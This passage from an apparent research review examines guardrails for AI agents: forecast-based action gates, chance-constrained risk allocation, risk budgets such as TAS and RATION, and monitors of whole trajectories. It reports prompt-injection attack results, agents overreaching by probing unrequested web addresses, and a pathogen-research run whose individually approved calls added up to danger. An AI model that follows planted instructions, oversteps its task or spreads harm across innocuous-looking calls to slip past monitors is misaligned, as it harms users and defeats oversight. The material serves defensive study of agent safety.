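The longer-range test is hard because the forecaster has to predict both the agent's next actions and the effects, and the recorded run is only one of many possible continuations. A guardrail that forecasts again before every action can correct an earlier miss if the harmful action hasn't happened yet, so long-range forecasts matter most when the current action causes the delayed harm, as with the changed Python installation.

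### Removing or inverting the forecast

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering it before it reached the agent. They removed the explanation, damaged it, replaced it with irrelevant text, or replaced it with filler. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed the same pattern, while Gemini's scores fell on both measures.

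The results show that some agents can be safe without a useful explanation, though they then finish less of their work. All four versions kept the world model's judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still act on the forecast, and we can't conclude from these results that the forecast was useless.

A fifth version also inverted the judgment, so the gate blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. In a sixth test, software ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and reported the actual result. The table gives safety adherence followed by task completion.

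| Agent's model | Normal gate | Inverted forecast | Sandbox result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The inverted gate had the best safety scores even though its forecasts were backwards. Most actions are harmless, so it probably blocked most of what the agents tried to do, which left them fewer chances to break rules. Interrupting agents can therefore improve safety adherence even without accurate forecasts.

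This doesn't show how much of the normal gate's benefit came from interruption. The normal gate barely changed Qwen's task completion, so it must have disrupted the work far less than the inverted one. A rough combined score, Qwen's average safety adherence multiplied by its average completion (both as fractions), is 0.64 without a forecast, 0.70 with the normal gate, 0.64 with irrelevant explanations and 0.12 with inverted forecasts. By this measure, the normal gate helped a little, partly because of its explanations.

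### What a better forecaster could change

The sandbox gives an almost perfect forecast of a single action, within the limits of the available safety checks. It raised Gemini's safety adherence by 10.2 points over the normal gate and slightly improved its task completion, but Qwen and GLM were no safer with it. Better forecasts can therefore help, but an agent may still break rules later or fail to find a safe alternative to the action it just tested.

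The search for an alternative can fail, as it did in one household run. The gate blocked an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't support that action, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

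*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of agents with error-free forecasts. The agents played simple games, navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm, and they could try a move in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

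Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the result or tested only the plan they already preferred. Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate and compare several alternatives. In their procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, which may account for part of the loss. They measured task success, not safety, but an agent that cannot use an exact simulation to reach its own goal may not use one well to avoid harm.

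Forecasts can also be least reliable where a checker matters most. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two world models on 700 deliberately difficult terminal scripts. The better model correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates success or failure, for 97% of the scripts that finished normally. It was right for only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory, and for 4 of the 13 that ended in an error. Both models tended to predict success, and wrongly predicting success is the more dangerous mistake for a checker. A larger model would solve only part of this problem, because the outcome can depend on facts about the machine that the world model doesn't have.

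### Fewer crashes without foresight

Safety can also improve during training without any sign that the system foresees danger. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars under a budget for collisions and other costs. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, to compare views of the road with descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A match with good driving earned extra reward, and a match with danger was meant to increase the penalty on cost.

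In the hardest driving setting, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and there was no detectable change at intermediate difficulty. The danger score cannot explain the improvement because it barely affected the penalty. Its weight was tiny, and the training method averaged it over many episodes, which removed any information about when a crash was approaching.

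Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores gave advance warning of collisions on a separate racing track. They compared the scores in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision with the scores at other times. A useful danger score would be higher before a collision more than half of the time, but all the scores they tested, including the danger score, were higher less than half of the time. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better. They did not repeat this test in the driving settings where crashes had fallen, so the scores might still give some warning there.

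The cars may instead have become less active. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. On the racing track, no car completed even one stage of the route in 1,000 test episodes. Average cost there rose almost in proportion to distance driven across the training methods, so a low cost mostly meant the car had barely moved.

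### Random interruption as a control

The most direct way to measure how much the forecast itself helps is to compare the guardrail with one that interrupts equally often but at random. Zhao and colleagues did not include this control. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did in *The Intervention Paradox*, although they measured task success, not safety. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict when an agent would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again.

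On 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent based on Qwen3 8B did best without interruptions, succeeding 57% of the time. When a critic interrupted it, the agent succeeded 51% of the time at the standard threshold and 54% at the best of six thresholds. Random interruptions at the critic's rate reduced success to 49%, so the critic's timing was slightly better than chance. The same critic cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 by about 26 points, although the critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones.

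Vasudev and colleagues explain these losses with a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. Then

$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a pilot on text-based household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the researchers estimated $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent failed only half of its tasks, the same rates would produce a loss of 22 points. Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on the factual questions by just 4 to 8 points, depending on the model.

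A random control is informative only if it interrupts at the same rate as the gate being tested. *MLE-World* (2026) compares two gates that decide whether to run a machine-learning experiment or rely on its predicted result. A gate based on the world model's confidence used 19% less running time than a random gate, with no detectable difference in quality. But the random gate ran optional experiments at a fixed rate of 50%, so a random gate with a lower rate might have saved as much time.

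Recall should also be compared with chance. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail with 847 rules on recorded runs of coding agents. It detected 86% of the runs that went wrong, but its alerts were no more likely than randomly timed ones to come soon after the agent's first wrong step. Many of those alerts would have come too late to prevent the harm.

*StepSafe* (2026) combines missed harm and lost work in one score:

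$$J = \text{recall} + \text{utility} - 1$$

If utility is the share of harmless runs that the guardrail lets continue, a guardrail that stops every run has a recall of 1 and a utility of 0, so $J = 0$. A guardrail that stops nothing also scores 0, as does one that stops 30% of runs at random, because its recall is 0.3 and its utility is 0.7. A positive score therefore means the guardrail picks out harmful runs better than chance.

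Detection scores don't measure what an agent does after an interruption, so testing that requires live runs. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares a guardrail that blocked 7.1% of the tool calls it checked with one that blocked 32.2%. The stricter guardrail did not improve safety proportionally. After a block, 64.6% of its runs reached the correct safe outcome, compared with 91.7% for the more selective one.

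Comparing runs of the same task with and without protection shows whether greater safety reduced the amount of useful work done. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers made this comparison for a coding agent and found 129 runs in which the guardrails prevented a harmful or otherwise abnormal action. In 100 of these, the agent still completed all the harmless work, which would have been impossible if the guardrails had refused everything. Across all the runs, not just these 129, the guardrails caused the agent to leave harmless work unfinished in 55.

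## Dividing a risk limit across the steps of a plan

Chance-constrained planning limits the risk of a whole run instead of judging each action against a fixed threshold. The user sets the highest acceptable probability of failure for the run, and the planner divides this limit among the steps. Control engineers developed the method for vehicles and spacecraft, which never follow a planned path exactly.

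### From one limit to a limit per step

Let $A_i$ be the event that a plan of $N$ steps fails at step $i$, for example because a robot hits a wall. The user's limit $\Delta$ applies to the probability of at least one failure. That probability is hard to calculate because it depends on the robot's possible positions at all the steps together. Boole's inequality gives planners a simple sum that is never smaller:

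$$\Pr(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_N) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(A_i)$$

If each step keeps its risk within its own limit $\delta_i$, and these limits add up to at most $\Delta$, the whole plan stays within $\Delta$, even if the steps are not independent.

Dividing a 1% limit equally over ten steps gives each step a limit of 0.1%. This is conservative because adding the steps' risks counts a run that fails at three steps three times. Suppose every step uses its full 0.1%. If no run fails more than once, the probability of failure is 1%. If the steps are independent, it is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 0.996%. If every failing run fails at all ten steps, it is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) argues that practical problems are usually much closer to the first case than the last, since hitting one obstacle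 rarely implies hitting another.

Equal shares usually waste more than the inequality does. Suppose nine of the ten steps cross open floor, with a 0.01% chance of collision each, and one step passes the corner of a wall. If the robot's position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, its planned path must keep this distance from the corner:

$$m(\delta) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

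Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 10$ cm and a share of 0.1%, the margin is 31 cm. The nine open steps need only 0.09% in total, so the planner can give the corner 0.91%. The margin there shrinks to 24 cm and the robot can take a shorter path, while the shares still add up to 1%. A larger share for an open step would not shorten the path, because no wall constrains it there.

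### Iterative risk allocation

In a real problem, nobody knows in advance which steps can make use of more risk. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, introduced iterative risk allocation, which finds them by planning repeatedly:

1. Give every step an equal share, $\delta_i = \Delta/N$.
2. Convert the shares into margins and find the best plan that respects them. This problem contains no randomness, so an ordinary planner can solve it.
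3. Calculate each step's actual failure probability $p_i$ under that plan. A step is active if the plan touches its margin, so that $p_i = \delta_i$, and inactive if $p_i$ is smaller.
4. Reduce the share of each inactive step to $\alpha\delta_i + (1-\alpha)p_i$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the freed allowance equally among the active steps and return to step 2. Stop when the plan no longer improves, or when all steps or none are active.

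In the robot example with $\alpha = 0.3$, the first round cuts each open step's share from 0.1% to 0.037% and raises the corner's share to 0.667%. The second round raises the corner's share to 0.837%, and further rounds bring it close to 0.91%.

No round can make the plan worse, because the old plan still satisfies the reduced shares and larger shares for the active steps only add options. A second paper by Ono and Williams, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proves that the search for the best shares is a convex problem when the motion is linear, the noise is normally distributed, the cost function is convex and the risk limit is at most 50%. Any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global optimum, but the algorithm can still stop before it finds the best division, because all steps may become active first. A teaching note by Ayton and Levine (2016), also titled *Iterative Risk Allocation*,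 points out that any optimal solver can do the planning in step 2.

Ono and Williams first tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seabed of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. The vehicle's average height above the seabed was 44% lower than with an older method that spread risk evenly. Its actual probability of failure was 3.7%, compared with less than 0.001% for the older method, which left almost all of the allowed risk unused. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends the idea to several agents that share one limit through a market for risk.

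### The p-Sulu planner

Ono, Williams and Blackmore built risk allocation into a full planner called p-Sulu. Its user lists goals, deadlines and places to avoid, and can set a separate risk limit for each group of requirements. In a simulated air-taxi flight, the limit was a 10% chance of missing the scenic part of the route but a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. Obstacles make the search harder because a path can pass each one on different sides. The planner searches the combinations of these choices and discards any that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

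Ono and colleagues compared ways of handling risk on 100 path-planning problems with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit.

| Method | Probability of failure | Path cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Sampling (100 samples) | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

Dividing the risk limit equally among the steps used only about 2% of the allowed risk. Optimising the shares cut the average cost by 8% and gave a lower-cost path in all 100 problems, but took more than 100 times as long. The sampling method, which estimates the risk from simulated runs, found lower-cost paths only by exceeding the risk limit.

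The researchers also tried a planner that charges a fixed penalty for a collision, like the weighted objectives described earlier. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on the obstacle's position, because going straight through sometimes scored better than going around. A penalty of 100 narrowed the range to 0.9% to 12.2%. A user therefore can't reliably set the probability of failure by choosing a penalty.

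In three air-taxi scenarios, an earlier planner that ignored noise had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone. p-Sulu reduced this to less than 0.003%, but its plans had 11% to 14% higher costs. In a simulated approach to the International Space Station, p-Sulu kept a cargo craft within risk limits of 0.5% and used only 0.2% more fuel than the earlier planner, whose path would almost certainly have failed.

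These simulations drew their noise from the planner's own model, so they confirm the calculations but not the model. The planner checks positions only at fixed moments, and one of its paths appears to cut across an obstacle between two checks. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, and the air-taxi plans took 1 to 6.5 minutes to compute.

### Replanning when the world changes

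Replanning lets an agent use new information, such as seeing another vehicle start to turn, but it can break a risk limit if every new plan gets a fresh allowance. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a racetrack that has two sharp bends. Taking either bend fast carries a 10% chance of crashing, and the limit for the whole track is 10%. The first plan is to take the first bend fast, which uses the entire allowance, and the second slowly. If the car gets through the first bend, the planner starts again with a new 10% allowance and takes the second bend fast as well. The total probability of a crash is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$.

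Their algorithm carries forward only what is left. Before each action, it calculates the probability $g_t$ that the action leads to a collision at the next step, and an upper bound $g_t^{\text{stop}}$ on the probability of a collision during an emergency stop after that. It subtracts both from the remaining budget:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t - g_t - g_t^{\text{stop}}$$

If the vehicle operates without a fixed end, the designer can add a small allowance to the budget at every step. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle brakes and stands still until one does. How fast the budget shrinks depends partly on what the vehicle observes. If it sees the other truck turn away, the same manoeuvre uses hardly any of the budget.

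Huang and colleagues prove that the total probability of a collision stays within the budget if the motion predictions are correct and the vehicle starts in a situation where a plan exists. In the proof, they also count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle runs into it.

In a simulated T-junction with a 1% limit, the budgeted planner collided in 1.0% of 1,000 trials. A planner that assumed it would receive the most likely future observations collided in 1.5%, but the difference is only about five collisions and may be due to chance. In a harder scenario with three trucks and a limit of one in a million, the budgeted planner's objective value (lower is better) was 9.6% lower than that of a replanning method that renewed its limit each time. Both could divide risk unevenly, so the 9.6% is not a gain over equal shares. The replanning method was overcautious because it planned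 as if it would observe nothing more. No planner collided in 1,000 trials of this scenario, but that is too few to test a limit of one in a million. The algorithm was also run on a real truck among virtual obstacles, and the truck stayed within its budget.

A planner can instead prepare for different observations in advance. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes RAO*, which builds a plan with branches for possible situations and removes branches that would break the risk limit. RAO* doesn't always find the best plan and gives no bound on how much worse its plan may be.

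### Expected violations and the probability of any violation

The sum in Boole's inequality is also the expected number of failed steps in a run. If $V$ is the number of violations, then

$$\Pr(V \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(A_i)$$

A planner that keeps expected violations below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of any violation below 1%. The reverse is not true. If a robot gets stuck against a wall for ten steps in one run out of 100, the probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of violations is 0.1. The two quantities are equal if every run ends at its first violation.

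Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, separate planners that charge one unit per violation, a special case of a limit on expected cost, from those that limit the probability of an event. They also criticise planners that give each location a fixed risk and add these up along the path. A tethered robot's chance of getting tangled depends on the route it took, not just on where it is. They calculate the risk of the whole path as

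$$1 - \prod_{i}\prod_{k}\big(1 - r_k(s_0,\dots,s_i)\big)$$

where $r_k(s_0,\dots,s_i)$ is the chance that hazard $k$ causes a failure at state $i$, given the path so far. Boole's inequality still holds when risk depends on history, but the planner can no longer look up each step's probability by location. It has to calculate it for each route, which makes the search much larger, so Xiao and colleagues guarantee the best path only for hazards that depend on the last two states. An AI agent's risk can reach further back, as in the case of the leaked certificate.

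### What a language-model agent lacks

Suppose the owner of the shared server accepts at most a 1% chance of severe loss, meaning losing files that somebody still needs. Deleting at once (plan A) has a 2% chance of severe loss, so a planner that must pick one plan rejects it. Archiving and checking first (plan B) has a 0.1% chance and asking the owner (plan C) has none, so both are allowed, and the planner picks B because it has the higher value. A planner that could choose between plans at random might still use plan A in about 47% of runs and plan B in the rest, because the overall chance would then be 1%.

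The choice of plan B is fairly robust, because its chance of severe loss could be almost ten times higher without changing the decision. Under the weighted objective, doubling that chance nearly ruled plan B out. But plan A would become acceptable if its estimated risk fell by half, so an underestimate could still lead the agent to accept it.

Chance-constrained planners calculate the probability of failure from a known model of the noise and a defined failure region, such as a map of the walls. Engineers can measure a vehicle's position errors, but nobody has a comparable distribution for the effects of an arbitrary tool call. Tool calls also lack a defined failure region, because whether a file is still needed may depend on what its users intend. Zhang and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose plan adds salt without first checking how salty the dish is, a failure the planner can't avoid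 unless someone has defined it.

A robot can also lower its risk gradually by moving a few centimetres further from a wall. A language-model agent usually has to add a separate action, such as making a backup, so raising its risk allowance may have no effect until the increase is large enough to permit a different plan. Su and colleagues note that current agents largely lack principled tools to quantify such margins while planning.

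### Joining language models to chance constraints

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 supply parts of what is missing. *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (2025) uses language, such as a warning that a forklift is off schedule, to shape a risk map, and a classical planner then finds the path with the lowest combined cost. But the map uses CVaR as a penalty, so the user can't set a maximum probability of failure.

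A language model can also translate a request into a formal problem for a classical planner. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested four reasoning models and found that adding a one-sentence constraint to the task roughly halved their performance, whether they translated the problem or planned directly. If the model mistranslates the failure region, the planner can stay within its risk limit and still cause harm. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) addresses this with a statistical guarantee on the translation of instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and in what order.

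A noise model is not always necessary. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits the probability of a false statement among the answers that a system accepts. The method draws samples until it can certify whether the limit is achievable. It covers single answers, which can be resampled without harm, but an agent can't delete a folder several times to learn how often that goes wrong.

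*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. Only the totals have to match, so unused allowance for hardware can cover an excess elsewhere. The budget limits expected harm rather than its probability, and someone still has to define and calibrate what counts as harm.

The closest match to the division of a limit over steps concerns reasoning errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies Boole's inequality to a model that checks each step and retries it if necessary:

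$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le N\,(q^R + \varepsilon)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $q$ bounds the chance that one attempt fails, $R$ is the number of attempts allowed per step, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that retries can't remove. With ten steps, a 1% limit, $q = 20\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05\%$, five attempts per step are enough. If $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1%, which is each step's equal share of the limit, no number of retries can bring the bound within the limit.

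## Enforcing a shared budget while the agent acts

A chance-constrained planner divides its risk limit over a plan it already has. A language-model agent usually chooses its next action only after seeing the result of the last one, so it has no full plan to divide the limit over. The software around the agent can instead keep a running total of the risk taken so far and check each proposed action against the remaining budget.

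### The budget check in TAS

Pan and colleagues built such an account, called TAS, with a budget of 20 units per run. TAS includes the amount charged so far in the agent's state, as does the training method Sauté RL.

TAS scores each action with the rules and the language-model rating described earlier. The rules first assign one of four risk levels, partly by counting danger words such as "send" and "delete". The levels have base values $b$ of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, and the rule-based cost is

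$$c = b \times f_{\text{op}} \times f_{\text{ext}} \times f_{\text{data}} + f_{\text{name}}$$

The factor $f_{\text{op}}$ is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for irreversible actions. A target outside the organisation multiplies the cost by 1.8, and personal data multiplies it by up to 2.5. The last term adds at most 2 for words such as "admin" in the tool's name. The language model, GPT-5 mini, rates the call from 0 to 1. TAS combines this rating with the rule-based cost, but the paper gives no formula for doing so.

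The rules treat some routine actions as highly risky. The name "send_email" contains two danger words, which puts the tool at the highest level. Even a message to a colleague then counts for at least $12 \times 1.8 = 21.6$, more than the whole budget. The agent can send email only if the model's rating lowers that figure enough to fit the budget.

TAS next samples 200 possible outcomes of the action, works out a cost for each, and sorts them. Its estimate is a weighted average of the 11 highest costs:

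$$\widehat M_t = \sum_{k=190}^{200} w_k\, c_{(k)}, \qquad w_k \propto e^{k/200}$$

This is a spectral risk measure, but the largest weight is only about 5% bigger than the smallest, so the estimate is nearly an unweighted average of the worst outcomes.

If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the run then ends. If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the previous state, and prompts the agent for a different action. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, TAS gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

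Suppose an agent is freeing space on the shared server. In the table below, the charges follow from the rules alone, and the tail estimates are invented.

| Proposed action | Remaining budget | Tail estimate | Decision | Cost charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of old folders | 20.0 | 0.5 | Allow | 0.4 |
| Write a summary file | 19.6 | 3.5 | Allow | 2.6 |
| Delete the first folder | 17.0 | 15.0 | Allow | 13.2 |
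| Delete the second folder | 3.8 | 15.0 | Reject | – |
| Archive the second folder | 3.8 | 3.5 | Allow | 2.6 |

The agent ends with 1.2 units, enough for reading but not for another write. The two deletions had the same score, so TAS allowed one and rejected the other only because of their order. A running account gives the limit to whichever risky action comes first, whereas iterative risk allocation gives more of it to the steps where it improves the plan.

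### What the check does not limit

TAS compares the tail risk of each step with the remaining budget, which does not limit the tail risk of the whole run. Suppose the budget is 20, and each of ten steps has a 1% chance of causing 60 units of harm and otherwise causes none. For a single step, the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes is $0.01 \times 60 / 0.05 = 12$, which is below 20, so TAS allows the step. As long as no harm occurs, the remaining budget stays at 20 and TAS allows each later step too. About 9.6% of runs end with 60 units of harm, so the average harm in the worst 5% of runs is 60, three times the budget.

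The gap arises because TAS subtracts a cost only after it has occurred. Huang and colleagues' truck planner subtracts the forecast risk of every manoeuvre, even if nothing happens. If TAS did the same with its tail estimate, the first step would leave 8 units and the second would fail the check. This method would be safer but also stop many harmless runs early.

The actual harm from a step can also exceed the estimate, as the harm of 60 does here. The estimate is an average over bad outcomes, so some outcomes lie above it even when the sampling is perfect. A set of 200 samples will also miss a rare disaster with a probability of 0.1%, such as the loss of needed files under plan B, about 82% of the time. And the samples come from the agent's own model, so a consequence the model never generates cannot raise the estimate.

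### Attack results for TAS

The main test used Agent Security Bench, in which an attacker either adds instructions to the user's request (direct injection) or plants them in what a tool returns (indirect injection). Averaged over four large models, TAS lowered the attack success rate from 76.89% to 45.15% for direct injection and from 48.60% to 29.73% for indirect injection. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (61.8% without TAS and 63.6% with it).

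These averages correspond to relative reductions of 41% and 39%, but the paper's text gives 47.95% and 70.25%. The first figure matches an average that includes two small models, but the second matches neither the four-model nor the six-model average.

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of TAS one at a time. Averaging their results over the same four models gives these attack success rates:

| Version | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
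|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Without the link between steps | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| Without spectral weights | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Average cost instead of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| Without the budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Removing the budget did the most damage, as expected, because the budget is the part that blocks actions. Several other figures are hard to interpret. Without the budget, TAS should behave much like an undefended agent, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 73% of the time against that version and 56% of the time with no defence. Replacing the spectral weights with equal ones would change the estimate by less than 1% of the spread among the 11 costs, yet direct attacks succeeded 17 percentage points more often. Either the equal-weights version differed in other ways too, or results vary a lot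 between runs.

Comparing the average with the tail estimate may also be unfair. An average is lower than a tail estimate of the same costs, so if the budget stayed at 20, the check became much looser. A smaller budget might have recovered part of the loss. Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and chose 20 based on results from the same benchmark, so another set of tools may need a different budget.

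On AgentDojo, TAS cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. The paper's "false-positive rate" for this test is the share of tasks not completed, and its "false-negative rate" is the attack success rate, so neither shows how often the risk scorer is wrong. For example, the undefended agent has a "false-positive rate" of 43% even though it flags nothing.

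In another test, the researchers corrupted 10% of the scores at random. Attack success hardly changed (45.6%), while task completion without attacks fell by about four points. Random errors partly cancel out over many samples, but an attacker who makes a harmful call look routine causes errors in the same direction, which averaging does not remove. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a guardrail in real use would not know. Any test that filled in this field would make the scorer look better than it is.

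### Counting activity in RATION

An account doesn't need judgments of harm if it counts things that software can measure exactly. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) do this in *RATION*, and trace their approach to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed risk-based access control, in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept and grants access accordingly. Few organisations adopted the idea, perhaps because ordinary permissions work well enough for people, who act slowly and face consequences. Du and colleagues argue that agents change this because they can take many permitted actions very quickly. In one of their examples, planted text leads an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

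RATION sets its limits before the run starts by using a language model to extract explicit constraints from the user's request. For example, a request to email a report to one address in at most two messages yields one permitted recipient and a maximum of two calls to the email tool.

Other limits come from past runs. A language model sorts earlier requests into categories, and each category gets a list of the tools that its harmless runs used. Each category also gets thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact third parties, and tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs, or the maximum if there are fewer than 20 runs.

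During the run, a simple program does the counting without calling a model. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the program instead holds it, prompts the agent to reread the request and consider whether the action is necessary, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the agent proposes the same call again, it will usually pass.

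After four such interventions, a threshold of 8 calls has grown to about 40, so it serves as a prompt to reconsider rather than a cap on activity. A hard cap at the same level would stop roughly one in twenty harmless runs for each quantity it covered.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap, a benchmark of attacks in 14 areas of work, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Task completion rose slightly under attack, from 65.7% to 69.1%, and was almost unchanged without attacks (80.4%, compared with 80.7%). A defence that removed more tools cut attack success further, to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of tasks under attack. Attacks succeeded more often when attackers could refine their planted text against RATION.

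The researchers then added the controls one by one, using the telecom part of DTap and a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

| Controls in use | DTap telecom: attack success | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus explicit totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
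| Plus behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Explicit constraints accounted for most of the fall in attack success, and many of them are yes-or-no rules, such as a permitted recipient. The two controls that keep running totals account for only 2.5 points of the 36-point fall on DTap telecom. On AgentDyn they account for about 18 of 52 points, though this split depends on the order in which the researchers added the controls. The thresholds drawn from past behaviour did not change attack success on DTap telecom. On AgentDyn they stopped some attacks but also lowered the task completion rate under attack by six points.

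Limits on activity suit agents that overreach even when nobody is attacking them. In one test, the web page the user asked for was missing, and undefended agents often started probing other addresses on the site. This led to unsafe behaviour in 10 of 12 runs without RATION and in none with it. The test did not measure the effect of the thresholds separately from that of the other controls.

A count of calls is a poor measure of harm when a single call can do great damage. Deleting a customer database and saving a draft each add one to the count. RATION also needs representative past runs. When Du and colleagues replaced them with runs on invented requests, completion of unattacked tasks on Agent Security Bench fell from 80% to 48%.

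### When the budget is money

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses exact tool prices to test whether telling agents their budget is enough to make them keep to it. It gives each of 765 tasks a budget of 50 and every tool a random price between 5 and 50.

Agents that knew the prices and how much they had spent still often overspent. GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget in 67.2% of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 87.6%. Every method that blocked unaffordable calls kept all runs within budget. A limit that the software does not enforce is therefore unreliable even when the agent has exact figures, and an agent under a safety budget has only estimates.

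Blocking alone doesn't help an agent spend well. The researchers' own method, INTENT, also forecasts what the rest of the plan will cost. A world model simulates the remaining tool calls as if each one worked, and a predictor estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that call $k$ will give the agent what it needs. If the agent keeps retrying until a call works, it needs $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average, so INTENT allows the next call only if

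$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{\text{price}_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. A search that costs 10 and works half the time, followed by a database query that costs 15 and works three quarters of the time, has a forecast cost of $20 + 20 = 40$.

With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks, compared with 30.9% when it was only told about the budget and 44.9% to 53.0% with three earlier enforcement methods. The block kept spending within the limit, and the forecast helped the agent finish more tasks. TAS has no such forecast and checks only whether the next step fits, so an agent can use most of its safety budget early and then be unable to complete the task.

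### Approved calls that add up to harm

A shared account can miss harm that no single call appears to cause, as with the leaked certificate. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among AI agents doing scientific research. They found 80 runs in which an existing monitor had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. In one, the agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for genes linked to antibiotic resistance, and then asked for a protein structure prediction.

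SciTrace has a language model judge each proposed call together with all earlier ones. It caught 63 of the 80 runs. In the pathogen case, it blocked the third call and directed the agent to a harmless organism instead. It caught about 80% of cases in most sciences but only 64% in information science, where the danger was more often a data leak. The judge's verdicts are also uncertain, since in an informal check they matched human labels less well in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry.

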